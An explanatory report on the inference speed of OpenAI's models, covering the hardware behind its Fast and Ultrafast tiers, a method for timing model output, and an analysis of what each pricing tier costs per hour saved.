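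OpenAI could have combined several smaller gains. If the kernel and draft model improvements were independent and went entirely into speed, together they would make generation about 44% faster (1.25 × 1.15). OpenAI reported those improvements in July for GPT-5.6, so they can't directly explain an increase for later models in October, but they show that software changes alone can increase speed by close to 50%.

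Speculative decoding also makes speed depend on the text, because the model accepts more guesses in predictable output, such as standard code, than in unusual prose. Tokens can arrive in small bursts.

### The Cerebras route

A provider can increase speed much more by changing the hardware. OpenAI has used chips from Cerebras, which makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, while manufacturers normally cut a wafer into many chips. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing capacity for fast responses. The $10 billion deal runs through 2028.

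The partnership's first product was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model that OpenAI released on February 12. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) describes it as a less powerful but faster version of OpenAI's latest coding model. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* reports that it generates more than 1,000 tokens per second and performs between the full GPT-5.3-Codex and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. It accepted only text and had a 128,000-token context window. Part of its speed came from its smaller size, so its 1,000 tokens per second is a poor guide to how fast the hardware can run a flagship model.

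The August preview of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast ran a full flagship model on the same type of chip, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI limited it to selected customers, including the trading firm Jane Street, and said it would widen access as capacity grew. OpenAI's engineers used the preview to investigate ongoing outages.

The Cerebras chip, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of memory spread across the wafer, next to its 900,000 processing cores. It can read 21,000 TB per second, over 2,600 times the 8 TB per second of each GPU in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts some of the model's layers on each wafer. For every token, the wafers work in turn, each passing its result to the next.

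With this design, memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Reading 100 GB at 21 petabytes per second takes about 5 microseconds, while generating a token at the actual top speed of 750 tokens per second takes 1,333 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must therefore go to calculation and coordination.

The wafer's disadvantages are its small memory and slow connections to other chips. 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026) puts the wafer's memory at 44 GB, compared with 288 GB for Nvidia's latest GPU, Rubin, and its connection speed at 150 GB per second, less than a sixth of a single Nvidia GPU's. The kind of memory Cerebras uses stopped getting denser between the last two generations of chip manufacturing, so a newer process would not add much capacity.

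The slow connections probably matter less for generation than 虎嗅网 suggests, because little data crosses them. The result that one wafer passes to the next might be 16,000 two-byte numbers, or 32 KB, which takes about 0.2 microseconds to send at 150 GB per second, plus a fixed delay for each transfer.

The small memory is a bigger problem, because it has to hold both the weights and the users' KV caches. Three wafers could store the 100 GB of weights from the example and would have 32 GB left, enough for six users with 5 GB of cache each. Eight GPUs could serve hundreds of users. A provider can add wafers, but it would be buying a lot of expensive hardware for few users.

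虎嗅网 therefore describes Cerebras's stock market value as a bet on distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one. On this view, the company will do well if models with 120 billion weights can match today's best within a year. At 4 bits per weight, even those models would take up 60 GB, more than one wafer can hold.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June, mtslive guessed in *The Sol Also Rises* that OpenAI had built Sol to fit Cerebras chips and given up some intelligence to do so. The post's main evidence is that the initial training run reportedly ended in March, two months after the Cerebras deal. This is weak evidence because OpenAI would have chosen the model's size before the run began, possibly before it signed the deal. The model can also be split across wafers, so it doesn't have to fit on one chip.

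### The Nvidia route and the hardware behind Sol Ultrafast

In September, OpenAI offered Ultrafast on GPUs for the first time. Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as Standard, according to Nvidia's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). OpenAI's head of inference, Philippe Tillet, credits kernels that Astra wrote. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's technology chief for computing, says the company used internal models to optimize the software.

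GPUs could plausibly reach the peak of 300 tokens per second. With speculative decoding at 3.36 tokens per pass, that speed requires only about 90 passes per second. In the batching example, even 64 users could each get 152 passes per second. Communication between chips would reduce that number, but a small batch could still reach 300 tokens per second.

| Service | Start (2026) | Hardware | Top speed, tokens per second | Model |
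|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 12 | Cerebras | over 1,000 | Smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast (preview) | August 13 | Cerebras | 750 | Full GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | September 29 | Nvidia Blackwell | 300 | Full GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | October 8 | Probably Nvidia GPUs | 300 | Full GPT-6.1 Sol |

GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast probably runs on Nvidia GPUs too, but the evidence is indirect. 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia GPUs over Cerebras chips for Sol Ultrafast. The article appeared when Astra Ultrafast was the only new Ultrafast service available, so someone may have confused the two models. Nvidia's post mentions only Astra.

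The published speeds support the report. After the release, 凤凰网 gave Sol the same peak as Astra, 300 tokens per second. Two models with the same peak probably run on similar hardware, and a service on Cerebras chips would likely come closer to the 750 tokens per second of the August preview.

Investors took the choice of Nvidia as a bad sign for Cerebras, whose shares fell 20% in a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling Cerebras a "close partner" and saying the two companies were still working together on speed. Analysts at the bank Citi, whom 杨 also quotes, thought it was too early to draw conclusions. They expect AI companies to launch their newest models on in-house chips and later move them to outside providers such as Cerebras. If OpenAI does this with Sol, Ultrafast could become faster without a change of model or name.

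### Whether a faster model gives the same answers

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the service hasn't changed, because the system picks tokens at random. The fair test of a speedup is therefore whether every possible answer is as likely as before. Speculative decoding preserves these probabilities in theory, and smaller batches, better kernels and new hardware very nearly preserve them, but quantization can change them more.

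Batches, kernels and hardware still make a small difference because computers round their results, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. A different batch size or chip can change the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny change that results can make the model choose a different one, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice.

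Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, with random selection turned off, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed mainly because the batch size changed with the load on the server. With kernels that give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but generation was slower.

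Rounding differences are very likely to change the output of a long task. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a coding task with 12,000 output tokens has a 70% chance of at least one change. The agent might then choose another variable name or try another fix. These changes don't systematically make answers worse, whereas quantization discards information from the model and can lower average quality.

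OpenAI and Cerebras have said their faster services preserve quality. OpenAI promised "no change in intelligence" for GPT-5.6 Sol in Fast mode. Cerebras said the August preview used the same weights, precision, context configuration and reasoning settings as the ordinary service. Both companies were selling the services they described, and neither statement covers the October 5 increase.

Cerebras also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service on GDPval, a test based on professional work, and 6.9 times as fast on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Cerebras compared only tasks on which the two services did equally well. That makes the speed comparison fair, but it leaves out any tasks on which the faster service did worse, so the results can't show whether quality stayed the same. If output really streamed 14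 times as fast, generation must have taken up about 88% of the standard service's time on the GDPval tasks and about 92% on the exam questions.

Sottiaux said that the number of tokens per second had increased. Less reasoning, which subscribers sometimes suspect when a model gets faster, would shorten the completion time but would not raise that number. Quantization, which lowers a model's numerical precision, would raise it. But OpenAI had other ways to gain 50%, so the increase alone is no reason to think that it quantized the models.

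## Measuring the speed yourself

No one appears to have published a before-and-after test of the October 5 speed increase for ChatGPT subscribers. The closest evidence is Artificial Analysis's measurements of the API, which the announcement didn't cover, and an August test by the software company WorkOS comparing a subscription with the API. But a subscriber can measure the current speed in an afternoon. The hard part is deciding what to time and which tokens to count.

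### A procedure

A speed test compares two conditions, such as the subscription and the API, or Standard and Fast, and keeps everything else the same.

1. Fix the model, reasoning level, prompt and tools. Write down the full model name, since "Sol" alone could mean several models. For a coding task, start every run from a fresh copy of the files, because an agent that finds earlier work has less to do.
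2. For each request, record when you send it, when the first token arrives and when the last one arrives. With the API, a short script can note the time as each piece of text comes in.
3. Take the number of output tokens and reasoning tokens from the usage record, which the API returns with each response. The visible text is a poor guide, since it leaves out most of the reasoning.
4. Calculate the streaming speed and the whole-run throughput separately.
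5. Alternate between the conditions, or run them at the same time, so that a busy hour slows both.
6. Repeat the test, ideally ten times per condition, and report the median along with the fastest and slowest runs.

The reasoning level matters most in the first step. Artificial Analysis measured a 2.5-second wait for GPT-6 Astra's first answer token at the low setting, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives 208 seconds at the highest. A user who changed the setting between two tests would hardly notice a 50% change in streaming speed.

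The two rates in step 4 are:

streaming speed = visible output tokens ÷ (time of last token − time of first visible token)

whole-run throughput = all output tokens ÷ (time of finish − time of first request)

The token counts and times have to cover the same part of the run. For example, a model that streams at 50 tokens per second might start after 2 seconds, generate 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, and then write a 1,000-token answer. The first visible word would arrive after 22 seconds and the last after 42.

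| Calculation | Tokens per second | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 visible tokens ÷ 20 s | 50 | Streaming speed |
| 2,000 tokens ÷ 42 s | 48 | Whole-run throughput |
| 1,000 visible tokens ÷ 42 s | 24 | Nothing useful: includes the reasoning time but not the reasoning tokens |
| 2,000 tokens ÷ 20 s | 100 | Nothing useful: includes the reasoning tokens but not the reasoning time |

If an app doesn't show token counts, you can use characters per second to compare a model with itself, because its tokenizer stays the same. To calculate this, you can paste the finished answer into a word processor to get the character count and divide that by the number of seconds between the first and last words appearing.

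A measured difference in speed is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If two conditions are equally fast and each is timed three times, all three runs of a given condition will beat all three of the other 1 time in 20. With four runs each, the chance is 1 in 70, and with ten it is 1 in 184,756. Results usually overlap, which makes small tests even weaker evidence.

A tester can't alternate between the old and new conditions once the provider has replaced the old one, as OpenAI did on October 5. A tester who expects such a change can measure at the same hours on several days before and after it, and track something that shouldn't change, such as the API's speed. For example, if the subscription goes from 30 to 48 tokens per second while the API goes from 50 to 54, the subscription has gained 60% and the API 8%. Dividing 1.60 by 1.08 gives a 48% gain specific to the subscription.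 The command-line version of Codex saves session logs on the user's computer, so someone who kept logs from September could still estimate the old whole-run throughput.

### What WorkOS found in August

The most careful public comparison of subscription and API speeds was done with GPT-5.6 Sol, before the increase. WorkOS's *When your Codex allowance runs out, use an API key* (2026) tests whether a developer who has used up their weekly allowance should buy credits or switch to the API. WorkOS used its open-source coding agent, pi, which can reach the same model through the API or through the Codex servers that a ChatGPT subscription uses.

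WorkOS gave the agent one long TypeScript programming task and ran it ten times by each route. Every run used the same prompt and tools, the maximum reasoning level, and its own copy of the code. The runs took place in two waves, with both routes in use at once. WorkOS then removed any text that could have revealed the route, and two models from a different family graded the results against criteria WorkOS had fixed in advance.

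| Median of 10 runs | API | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 1,296 s | 1,971 s |
| Output tokens | 59,149 | 61,201 |
| Reasoning tokens | 33,119 | 34,253 |
| Quality score (out of 100) | 86.0 | 85.5 |

The subscription took 1.52 times as long. Longer reasoning can't explain the gap, because the token counts differed by only about 3%.

The quality scores were nearly equal. Randomly shuffling the 20 scores into two groups would produce a difference in averages at least as large as the one WorkOS found 98% of the time. WorkOS designed the test to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The result is still good evidence that subscribers were not getting a noticeably worse model.

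WorkOS then ran a smaller test on a weekday, with four runs per route, and added each service's faster tier. OpenAI calls its faster tier Fast, though its name in the API was priority processing until July 30, 2026.

| Route and tier | Median time | Median whole-run throughput, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| API, priority | 1,052 s | 56.0 |
| API, Standard | 1,544 s | 39.2 |
| Codex subscription, Fast | 1,569 s | 39.4 |
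| Codex subscription, Standard | 2,230 s | 28.1 |

The subscription again took 1.44 times as long. Fast mode, which used credits at 2.5 times the standard rate, only brought Codex up to the API's ordinary speed. WorkOS turned on Fast mode by sending the same setting as OpenAI's Codex program, and inferred from the higher speed that the servers had accepted it.

The delay probably arose on OpenAI's side. WorkOS also sent six runs to the API through a gateway operated by the internet company Cloudflare. Their median was 1,376 seconds, close to the direct API time, so the extra stop added little time. In the weekday test, all 20 errors during runs occurred on the subscription route. WorkOS infers that OpenAI serves the same model from separate groups of machines with different capacities, but it has no inside knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

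The tests covered one kind of task, one account on one plan, one region and five days. WorkOS ran them itself, using its own agent, and OpenAI's Codex app might manage its requests differently. WorkOS published median times but not their spread, so readers can't see how much the two groups overlapped. This matters more for the weekday test, which had only four runs in each group. But the gap was similar in both tests, and WorkOS's precautions rule out the most obvious errors, so the subscription was very likely slower than the API for this kind of work in August.

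### Why 28.1 is not Sottiaux's 30

WorkOS's 28.1 tokens per second and the main experiment's roughly 31 (61,201 tokens in 1,971 seconds) are close to the 30 that Sottiaux gave as the speed before October 5, but only by coincidence. WorkOS divided all output tokens by the time for the whole run, which included waiting for first tokens, running tools and recovering from errors. Sottiaux gave a streaming speed for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released in August.

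WorkOS's subscription runs must have streamed faster than 28.1 tokens per second, because that figure includes time spent on tools and waiting. In early September, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 68 tokens per second through the API at the maximum reasoning level. A typical API run in the weekday test produced about 60,500 tokens (39.2 per second × 1,544 seconds). Generating them at 68 per second takes 890 seconds, which leaves about 650 seconds for tools and waiting. If the subscription runs spent the same time on these, they generated about 62,700 tokens in the remaining 1,580 seconds, or 40 per second. The main experiment gives the same estimate.

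By this estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol streamed about 1.7 times as fast through the API as through the subscription. The true gap was probably somewhat smaller, because the errors took up some of the subscription's time. Other signs also suggest that Codex users were getting slower output than API customers before October.

In the same example, raising the subscription's streaming speed by 50%, from 40 to 60 tokens per second, would shorten the run from 2,230 seconds to about 1,700. Whole-run throughput would rise by 31%, from 28.1 to about 37 tokens per second. A developer who measured only throughput might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had delivered less than the advertised 50%.

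### API speeds around October 5

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra through the API both before and after the increase. The figures below are output speeds in tokens per second.

| Reasoning level | Early September | Mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 50 |
| Medium | 44 | 50 |
| High | 49 | 52 |
| Extra high | 51 | 53 |
| Max | 54 | 54 |

The average rose 6%, from 49 to 52. That is well short of 50%, as one would expect if the October 5 change applied only to ChatGPT subscribers. The API figures don't show whether subscribers got the promised speed.

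Later readings varied much more. By late October, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*, the Korean version of Artificial Analysis' page on the model, listed 71 tokens per second. Another Artificial Analysis reading that fall, for the same model and setting, was 39. Speed rose 31% between September's reading of 54 and late October's 71, and someone comparing the two might have credited Sottiaux's announcement, but the API was still at 54 more than a week after the announcement.

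GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer example of why one speed reading before a date and one after it can't show what caused a change. The announcement didn't mention this model, yet its API speed at the maximum setting rose 50%, from 68 tokens per second in early September to 102 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*. OpenAI may have improved its software, or the machines may have become less crowded as customers moved to newer models.

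A change in method can also look like a change in speed. Artificial Analysis at one point defined "time per task" as generation time only, excluding the wait for the first token. It later calculated the figure by dividing the number of output tokens by an end-to-end speed, which includes that wait. Its pages have listed both 19.1 and 22.2 minutes per task for Astra at the maximum setting, and the change in definition could explain part of the difference.

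Rival models mostly ran at similar speeds. In September, Astra generated 54 tokens per second, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*) but far fewer than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 at 79 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Sonnet 5*). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its high setting, at 75. Some less well-known models are much faster. Artificial Analysis' *Modellvergleich* lists Celeris-1 at 1,619 tokens per second and K2 Horizon at 879.

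Artificial Analysis's launch article on GPT-6.1 Sol compared the model's cost and token use with those of other models but did not include its speed. Artificial Analysis's live pages are a better source for choosing between current models, because these figures go out of date within weeks. The company has separate listings for the Standard, Fast and Ultrafast versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

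### How tests mislead

Hidden reasoning causes the largest errors. In the comparison with xAI's Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol streamed at 102 tokens per second and Grok at 60, but GPT-5.6 Sol took 91.6 seconds to produce its first visible token, compared with Grok's 10.8. A 500-token answer therefore took 96.5 seconds with GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.2 with Grok. The signs of hidden reasoning are a long delay followed by normal streaming, and a token count far too large for the visible text.

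The reasoning level changes the total time even if the streaming speed stays the same. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 88 hours to answer a full set of test questions at the high setting, 150 at extra high and roughly 270 at maximum. If a provider lowered the default reasoning level without announcing it, the usage record would show fewer reasoning tokens per task.

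Text also tends to arrive in bursts, partly because of speculative decoding and partly because servers and networks group tokens before delivering them. Suppose a model producing 50 tokens per second sends a 100-token answer in five pieces of 20 tokens, 0.4 seconds apart. Only 1.6 seconds pass between the first piece and the last, so dividing 100 by 1.6 gives 62.5 tokens per second, which is too high. Leaving out the 20 tokens in the first piece, which the model generated before the timing began, gives the correct 50. A longer answer also reduces the error. With 1,000 tokens in 50 such pieces, counting every token gives 51. In a log of arrival times, bursts appear as groups of tokens with nearly identical times, separated by gaps.

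A repeated prompt can be faster because the provider can reuse its cache if the start of the prompt matches one it recently processed. Later runs then have a much shorter wait for the first token than the first run, but stream at nearly the same speed. The usage record lists the reused input as cached tokens. Someone who tests Standard and then Fast on the same route might credit Fast with a gain that came from the cache. Always testing the subscription before the API doesn't cause this problem if the two routes don't share a cache. Starting each prompt with a different random line prevents reuse. For a test meant to reflect ordinary work, it is better to do one practice run per condition and discard it.

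If both conditions slow down and recover together, the cause is probably a busy service. Measuring one in the morning and the other at midnight would make the effect of load look like a difference between the services. WorkOS avoided this by running both routes at once. OpenAI calculates its speed guarantee for the API's Fast tier from the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half of the requests in a period that just meets a target of 80 tokens per second could be slower than that.

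Errors and retries lower the throughput of a whole run without affecting how fast the model streams. One of WorkOS's four Fast runs in Codex spent 4,293 seconds on 11 errors. Fast was 1.42 times as fast as Standard with that run included and 1.53 times as fast without it. Such a run distorts an average much more than a median. If three runs take 1,400, 1,450 and 1,500 seconds and a fourth takes 4,300, the average is 2,163 seconds, longer than any normal run, while the median is 1,475.

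Whether to count a failed run depends on the purpose of the test. A test of streaming speed can leave it out, but a test meant to help choose which service to pay for should include it, because customers lose that time too. It is best to decide this before seeing the results, because testers may be tempted to drop only the runs that contradict what they expected. In a log, retries appear as long gaps in the middle of a run, usually with an error message and a second copy of the same request.

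A tester comparing models from different companies can check whether their tokenizers differ by giving each model the same long text and comparing the input token counts in the usage records. If the counts are 1,000 and 1,200, the second model needs 20% more tokens per second to write the same text in the same time. The ratio varies with the language and kind of text, so the sample should resemble the real work.

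Even after correcting for tokenizers, the model that streams faster may take longer to finish. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Gemini streamed at 108 tokens per second and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64. But Gemini took 164 seconds per task, compared with 125 for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it used about 12,000 tokens per task rather than about 3,000. Astra also streamed more slowly than GPT-5.6 Sol in September but finished OpenAI's computer-use tasks much sooner. Streaming speed is the right measure for checking the October 5 claim, but to choose between models, a tester should time complete tasks and have someone check the results without knowing which model produced them.

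## Choosing between Standard, Fast and Ultrafast

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released successors to the two models it had sped up in October, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and cut Astra's token price by 20% (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Customers can now choose among four models and three interactive speeds. In the API, Fast costs twice the Standard price and Ultrafast costs six times the Standard price, though Ultrafast is temporarily discounted for GPT-6.2.

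The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. They are in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Tier | Speed in the API | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 50 tokens per second | $10 / $50 | $2 / $10 | $8 / $40 | $2 / $10 | API customers, and subscribers whose plan includes the model |
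| Fast | Up to 2.5 times Standard | $20 / $100 | $4 / $20 | $16 / $80 | $4 / $20 | The same |
| Ultrafast | Up to 6 times Standard, or 300 tokens per second | $60 / $300 | $12 / $60 | $24 / $120 through February 28, 2027, then $48 / $240 | $6 / $30 through February 28, 2027, then $12 / $60 | API customers with Ultrafast access, Pro $500, eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces; Pro $200 for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex only |

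OpenAI gave the Ultrafast speeds for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the speed of GPT-6.2 may differ. The Standard speed is roughly what Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra.

There is now little reason to start a new project on GPT-6 Astra. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that GPT-6.2 Astra set new benchmark highs at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. On Ultrafast, it costs 60% less per token than GPT-6 Astra until the end of February.

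OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by 50% when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and Fast then doubles both. A request with 300,000 input and 5,000 output tokens costs $6.38 on Standard and $12.75 on Fast. Trimming the prompt to 270,000 tokens cuts the Standard cost by more than half, to $2.95. The long-prompt surcharge doesn't apply to people who use Codex signed in with ChatGPT.

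### Cheaper options for work that can wait

Batch, which processes requests in bulk, costs half as much as Standard for all four models. Flex, a slower tier, also costs half as much and is available for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not for either GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI is phasing out Flex and won't add it to new models.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI instead offers discounts on background requests. Customers pay 30% less than Standard if they can wait up to two hours, and 40% less if they can wait up to eight hours.

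Batch suits large sets of independent requests, such as classifying 10,000 documents. It is a poor fit for an agent, which needs the result of each call before making the next. If each of 20 calls waited an hour in a queue, a ten-minute task would take just over 20 hours.

### Who can get Ultrafast, and how quickly it uses an allowance

Most ChatGPT subscribers could not use GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast when it came out on October 8. OpenAI included it in the $500 Pro plan and in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Subscribers on Plus, Business and the $100 and $200 Pro plans did not get it, even if they bought credits. The exclusion may help explain why so few voters on Codex Resets applauded that day's changes.

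Keverenge reports that $200 Pro subscribers got Ultrafast for the first time in November, starting with Sol, while $500 subscribers could use it with both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the $200 plan's access as "GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex only", and use counts toward the plan's existing limits. At the start of December, the Plus, Business and $100 Pro plans still did not have Ultrafast.

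On the $500 plan, Ultrafast first uses the included allowance, at 8 times the Standard rate for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Once the allowance runs out, it uses credits at 6 times the Standard rate. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI reduces the credit rate to 3 times Standard through February 28. Because included usage always goes first, a subscriber can't save it for ordinary work and pay for Ultrafast at the lower credit rate.

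OpenAI warns that the multiples for allowance use do not describe speed increases. They are easy to confuse because the figures match. Ultrafast uses the allowance at 8 times the Standard rate, and OpenAI advertises it in Codex as up to 8 times as fast as Standard. Fast uses the allowance at 2.5 times the Standard rate and is up to 2.5 times as fast in the API.

In Codex, Fast may deliver much less than 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *Speed* put the increase at 1.5 times for the older GPT-5.4, and WorkOS measured about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that still holds, a subscriber uses 2.5 times the allowance to generate output 1.5 times as fast. Through December 31, Business subscribers have no cost reason to leave Fast off on supported models, because it uses their allowance or credits at the Standard rate.

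While the model is generating, Ultrafast drains an allowance up to 48 times as fast as Standard, because each token counts 8 times as much and tokens arrive up to 6 times as fast as at the new default speed. An allowance that would cover 40 hours of continuous generation on Standard could run out in 50 minutes on Ultrafast, after producing an eighth as much output. Pauses for tools would make the allowance last longer but would not increase the output.

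OpenAI says its support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit sooner than expected, and a task can use allowance even if it fails. The Codex desktop app shows which recent chats used the most credits, with the model, reasoning effort and, when available, speed of each, so the list is worth checking after a first Ultrafast task.

API customers also need access to Ultrafast before they can request it. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* tells organizations with access to set the service tier to "ultrafast" on each request to the Responses API. For agents, it recommends keeping one connection open across tool calls to avoid the delay of reconnecting.

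Developers can make Fast the default for a whole project, but then they pay double for every request that doesn't specify another tier, including overnight jobs. OpenAI advises against running large data-processing jobs on Fast. Each API response includes the tier that handled the request, so developers can check what they are paying for.

### What an hour saved costs

A coding task with 50,000 uncached input tokens and 12,000 output tokens costs $0.22 on GPT-6.1 Sol, with $0.10 for input and $0.12 for output. The same task costs $1.32 on Sol's Ultrafast mode and $1.10 on GPT-6 Astra's Standard mode.

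The table assumes that each model writes the same number of tokens and streams at 50 tokens per second on Standard, 125 on Fast and 300 on Ultrafast. The price per hour saved is the extra cost over Standard for the same model, divided by the time saved.

| Model and tier | Cost of the task | Generation time | Time saved | Price per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Standard | $0.22 | 240 s | | |
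| GPT-6.1 Sol, Fast | $0.44 | 96 s | 144 s | $5.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | $1.32 | 40 s | 200 s | $19.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast (through February) | $0.66 | 40 s | 200 s | $7.92 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Standard | $0.88 | 240 s | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast (through February) | $2.64 | 40 s | 200 s | $31.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | $1.10 | 240 s | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | $6.60 | 40 s | 200 s | $99.00 |

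Sol Ultrafast saves 200 seconds for an extra $1.10, or about $20 per hour saved. Most professional developers cost their employers more than that, so Ultrafast is worth the price if the developer would otherwise just wait. If the developer does useful work during half of the wait, Ultrafast saves only half as much of their time, and the price doubles to about $40 per hour saved.

If Fast runs at 2.5 times the Standard speed, it provides most of the time saving at a much lower price than Ultrafast. Going from Fast to Ultrafast then saves another 56 seconds for another $0.88, or about $57 per hour saved. But Fast may be slower than that. At 84 tokens per second, the median Vercel recorded for GPT-6 Astra, Fast would save only 97 seconds, and Ultrafast would save another 103 at about $31 per hour saved. It therefore makes sense to measure Fast's speed before choosing between the two.

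Ultrafast also multiplies the price of input by six, so the amount of input matters too. In the Sol example, the output alone would cost $10.80 per hour saved, and the input adds $9. An agent also resends much of its earlier conversation with every call, usually at the lower cached-input price. If 20 calls resend a total of 800,000 cached tokens, the price per hour saved rises from about $20 to $27 on GPT-6.1 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, whose cached input costs ten times as much, it rises from $99 to $171.

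Ultrafast saves the same number of seconds when tools are slow, but those seconds can be less useful. If the tools take 30 minutes, the task finishes in about 31 minutes instead of 34. By then, a developer has probably turned to other work and won't notice the difference. Tasks dominated by tools also often produce fewer output tokens. With 3,000 output tokens and the same input, Ultrafast saves 50 seconds for $0.65, or about $47 per hour saved.

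If nobody is waiting for the results, the time saved is worth nothing, and a set of such requests with the same number of tokens would cost $0.11 on Batch, a twelfth of the Ultrafast price. When ten people are waiting for one result, Sol Ultrafast costs only $2 per person-hour saved.

A faster tier also makes mistakes more expensive. An hour of continuous output from GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.80 on Standard and $64.80 on Ultrafast, because Ultrafast generates tokens six times as fast and each token costs six times as much. Ten minutes of useless output would cost $0.30 on Standard and $10.80 on Ultrafast.

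According to Keverenge, early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks early. One project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted coding improvements. Sottiaux replied that OpenAI had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. A developer can test a new kind of task on Standard and switch to a faster tier once the model completes it reliably.

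### Making the decision

The cheapest way to save time is often to generate fewer tokens, so the speed tier should come last:

1. Find out whether anyone is waiting. If not, use Batch or a background request where the work allows it, and Standard otherwise.
2. Check whether generation takes up most of the wait. If a test run or a slow database does, speed that up first.
3. Try a lower reasoning effort or a smaller model, and keep it if the results are good enough.
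4. If the wait is still too long, try Fast, then Ultrafast, and compare the extra cost with the value of the time saved.

Willison's tests show how much the third step can save. He asks each new model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, which the model produces as code. The table gives the cost per drawing in cents.

| Model | High effort | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41 | 6.74 | 13.69 |
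| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55 | 17.70 | 88.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37 | 33.85 | 63.21 |

The prompt is very short, so nearly all of the cost is output. At $10 per million output tokens, that cost implies that GPT-6.2 Sol wrote about 2,400 tokens at high effort and 13,700 at max. If it streamed at 50 tokens per second, the drawings took 48 and 274 seconds. Ultrafast could cut the max drawing to 46 seconds, but it would cost 41 cents even at the promotional price. High effort on Standard takes about as long as max effort on Ultrafast and costs about one-seventeenth as much.

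The max drawing was better, with a more convincing pedaling pose and clearer handlebars. How much that difference matters depends on the task, and with only one drawing per setting, we can't tell how much of it was luck. But the cost differences are large enough that it makes sense to try a lower effort before paying for speed.

In the same figures, GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra at high effort, about 2,900 compared with 3,700, but more at max, about 22,000 compared with 12,600. The drawing at max also cost more, despite the lower token price. This is an exception to the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A customer who moves to GPT-6.2 and keeps the effort at max could wait longer than before.

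Lowering the effort can also make a larger model practical. OpenAI says Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort, and suggests that people who get good results from Sol at high effort try Astra at low or medium. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, so switching saves money only if Astra uses less than a quarter of the tokens. If the two models stream at the same speed, switching saves time whenever Astra uses fewer tokens.

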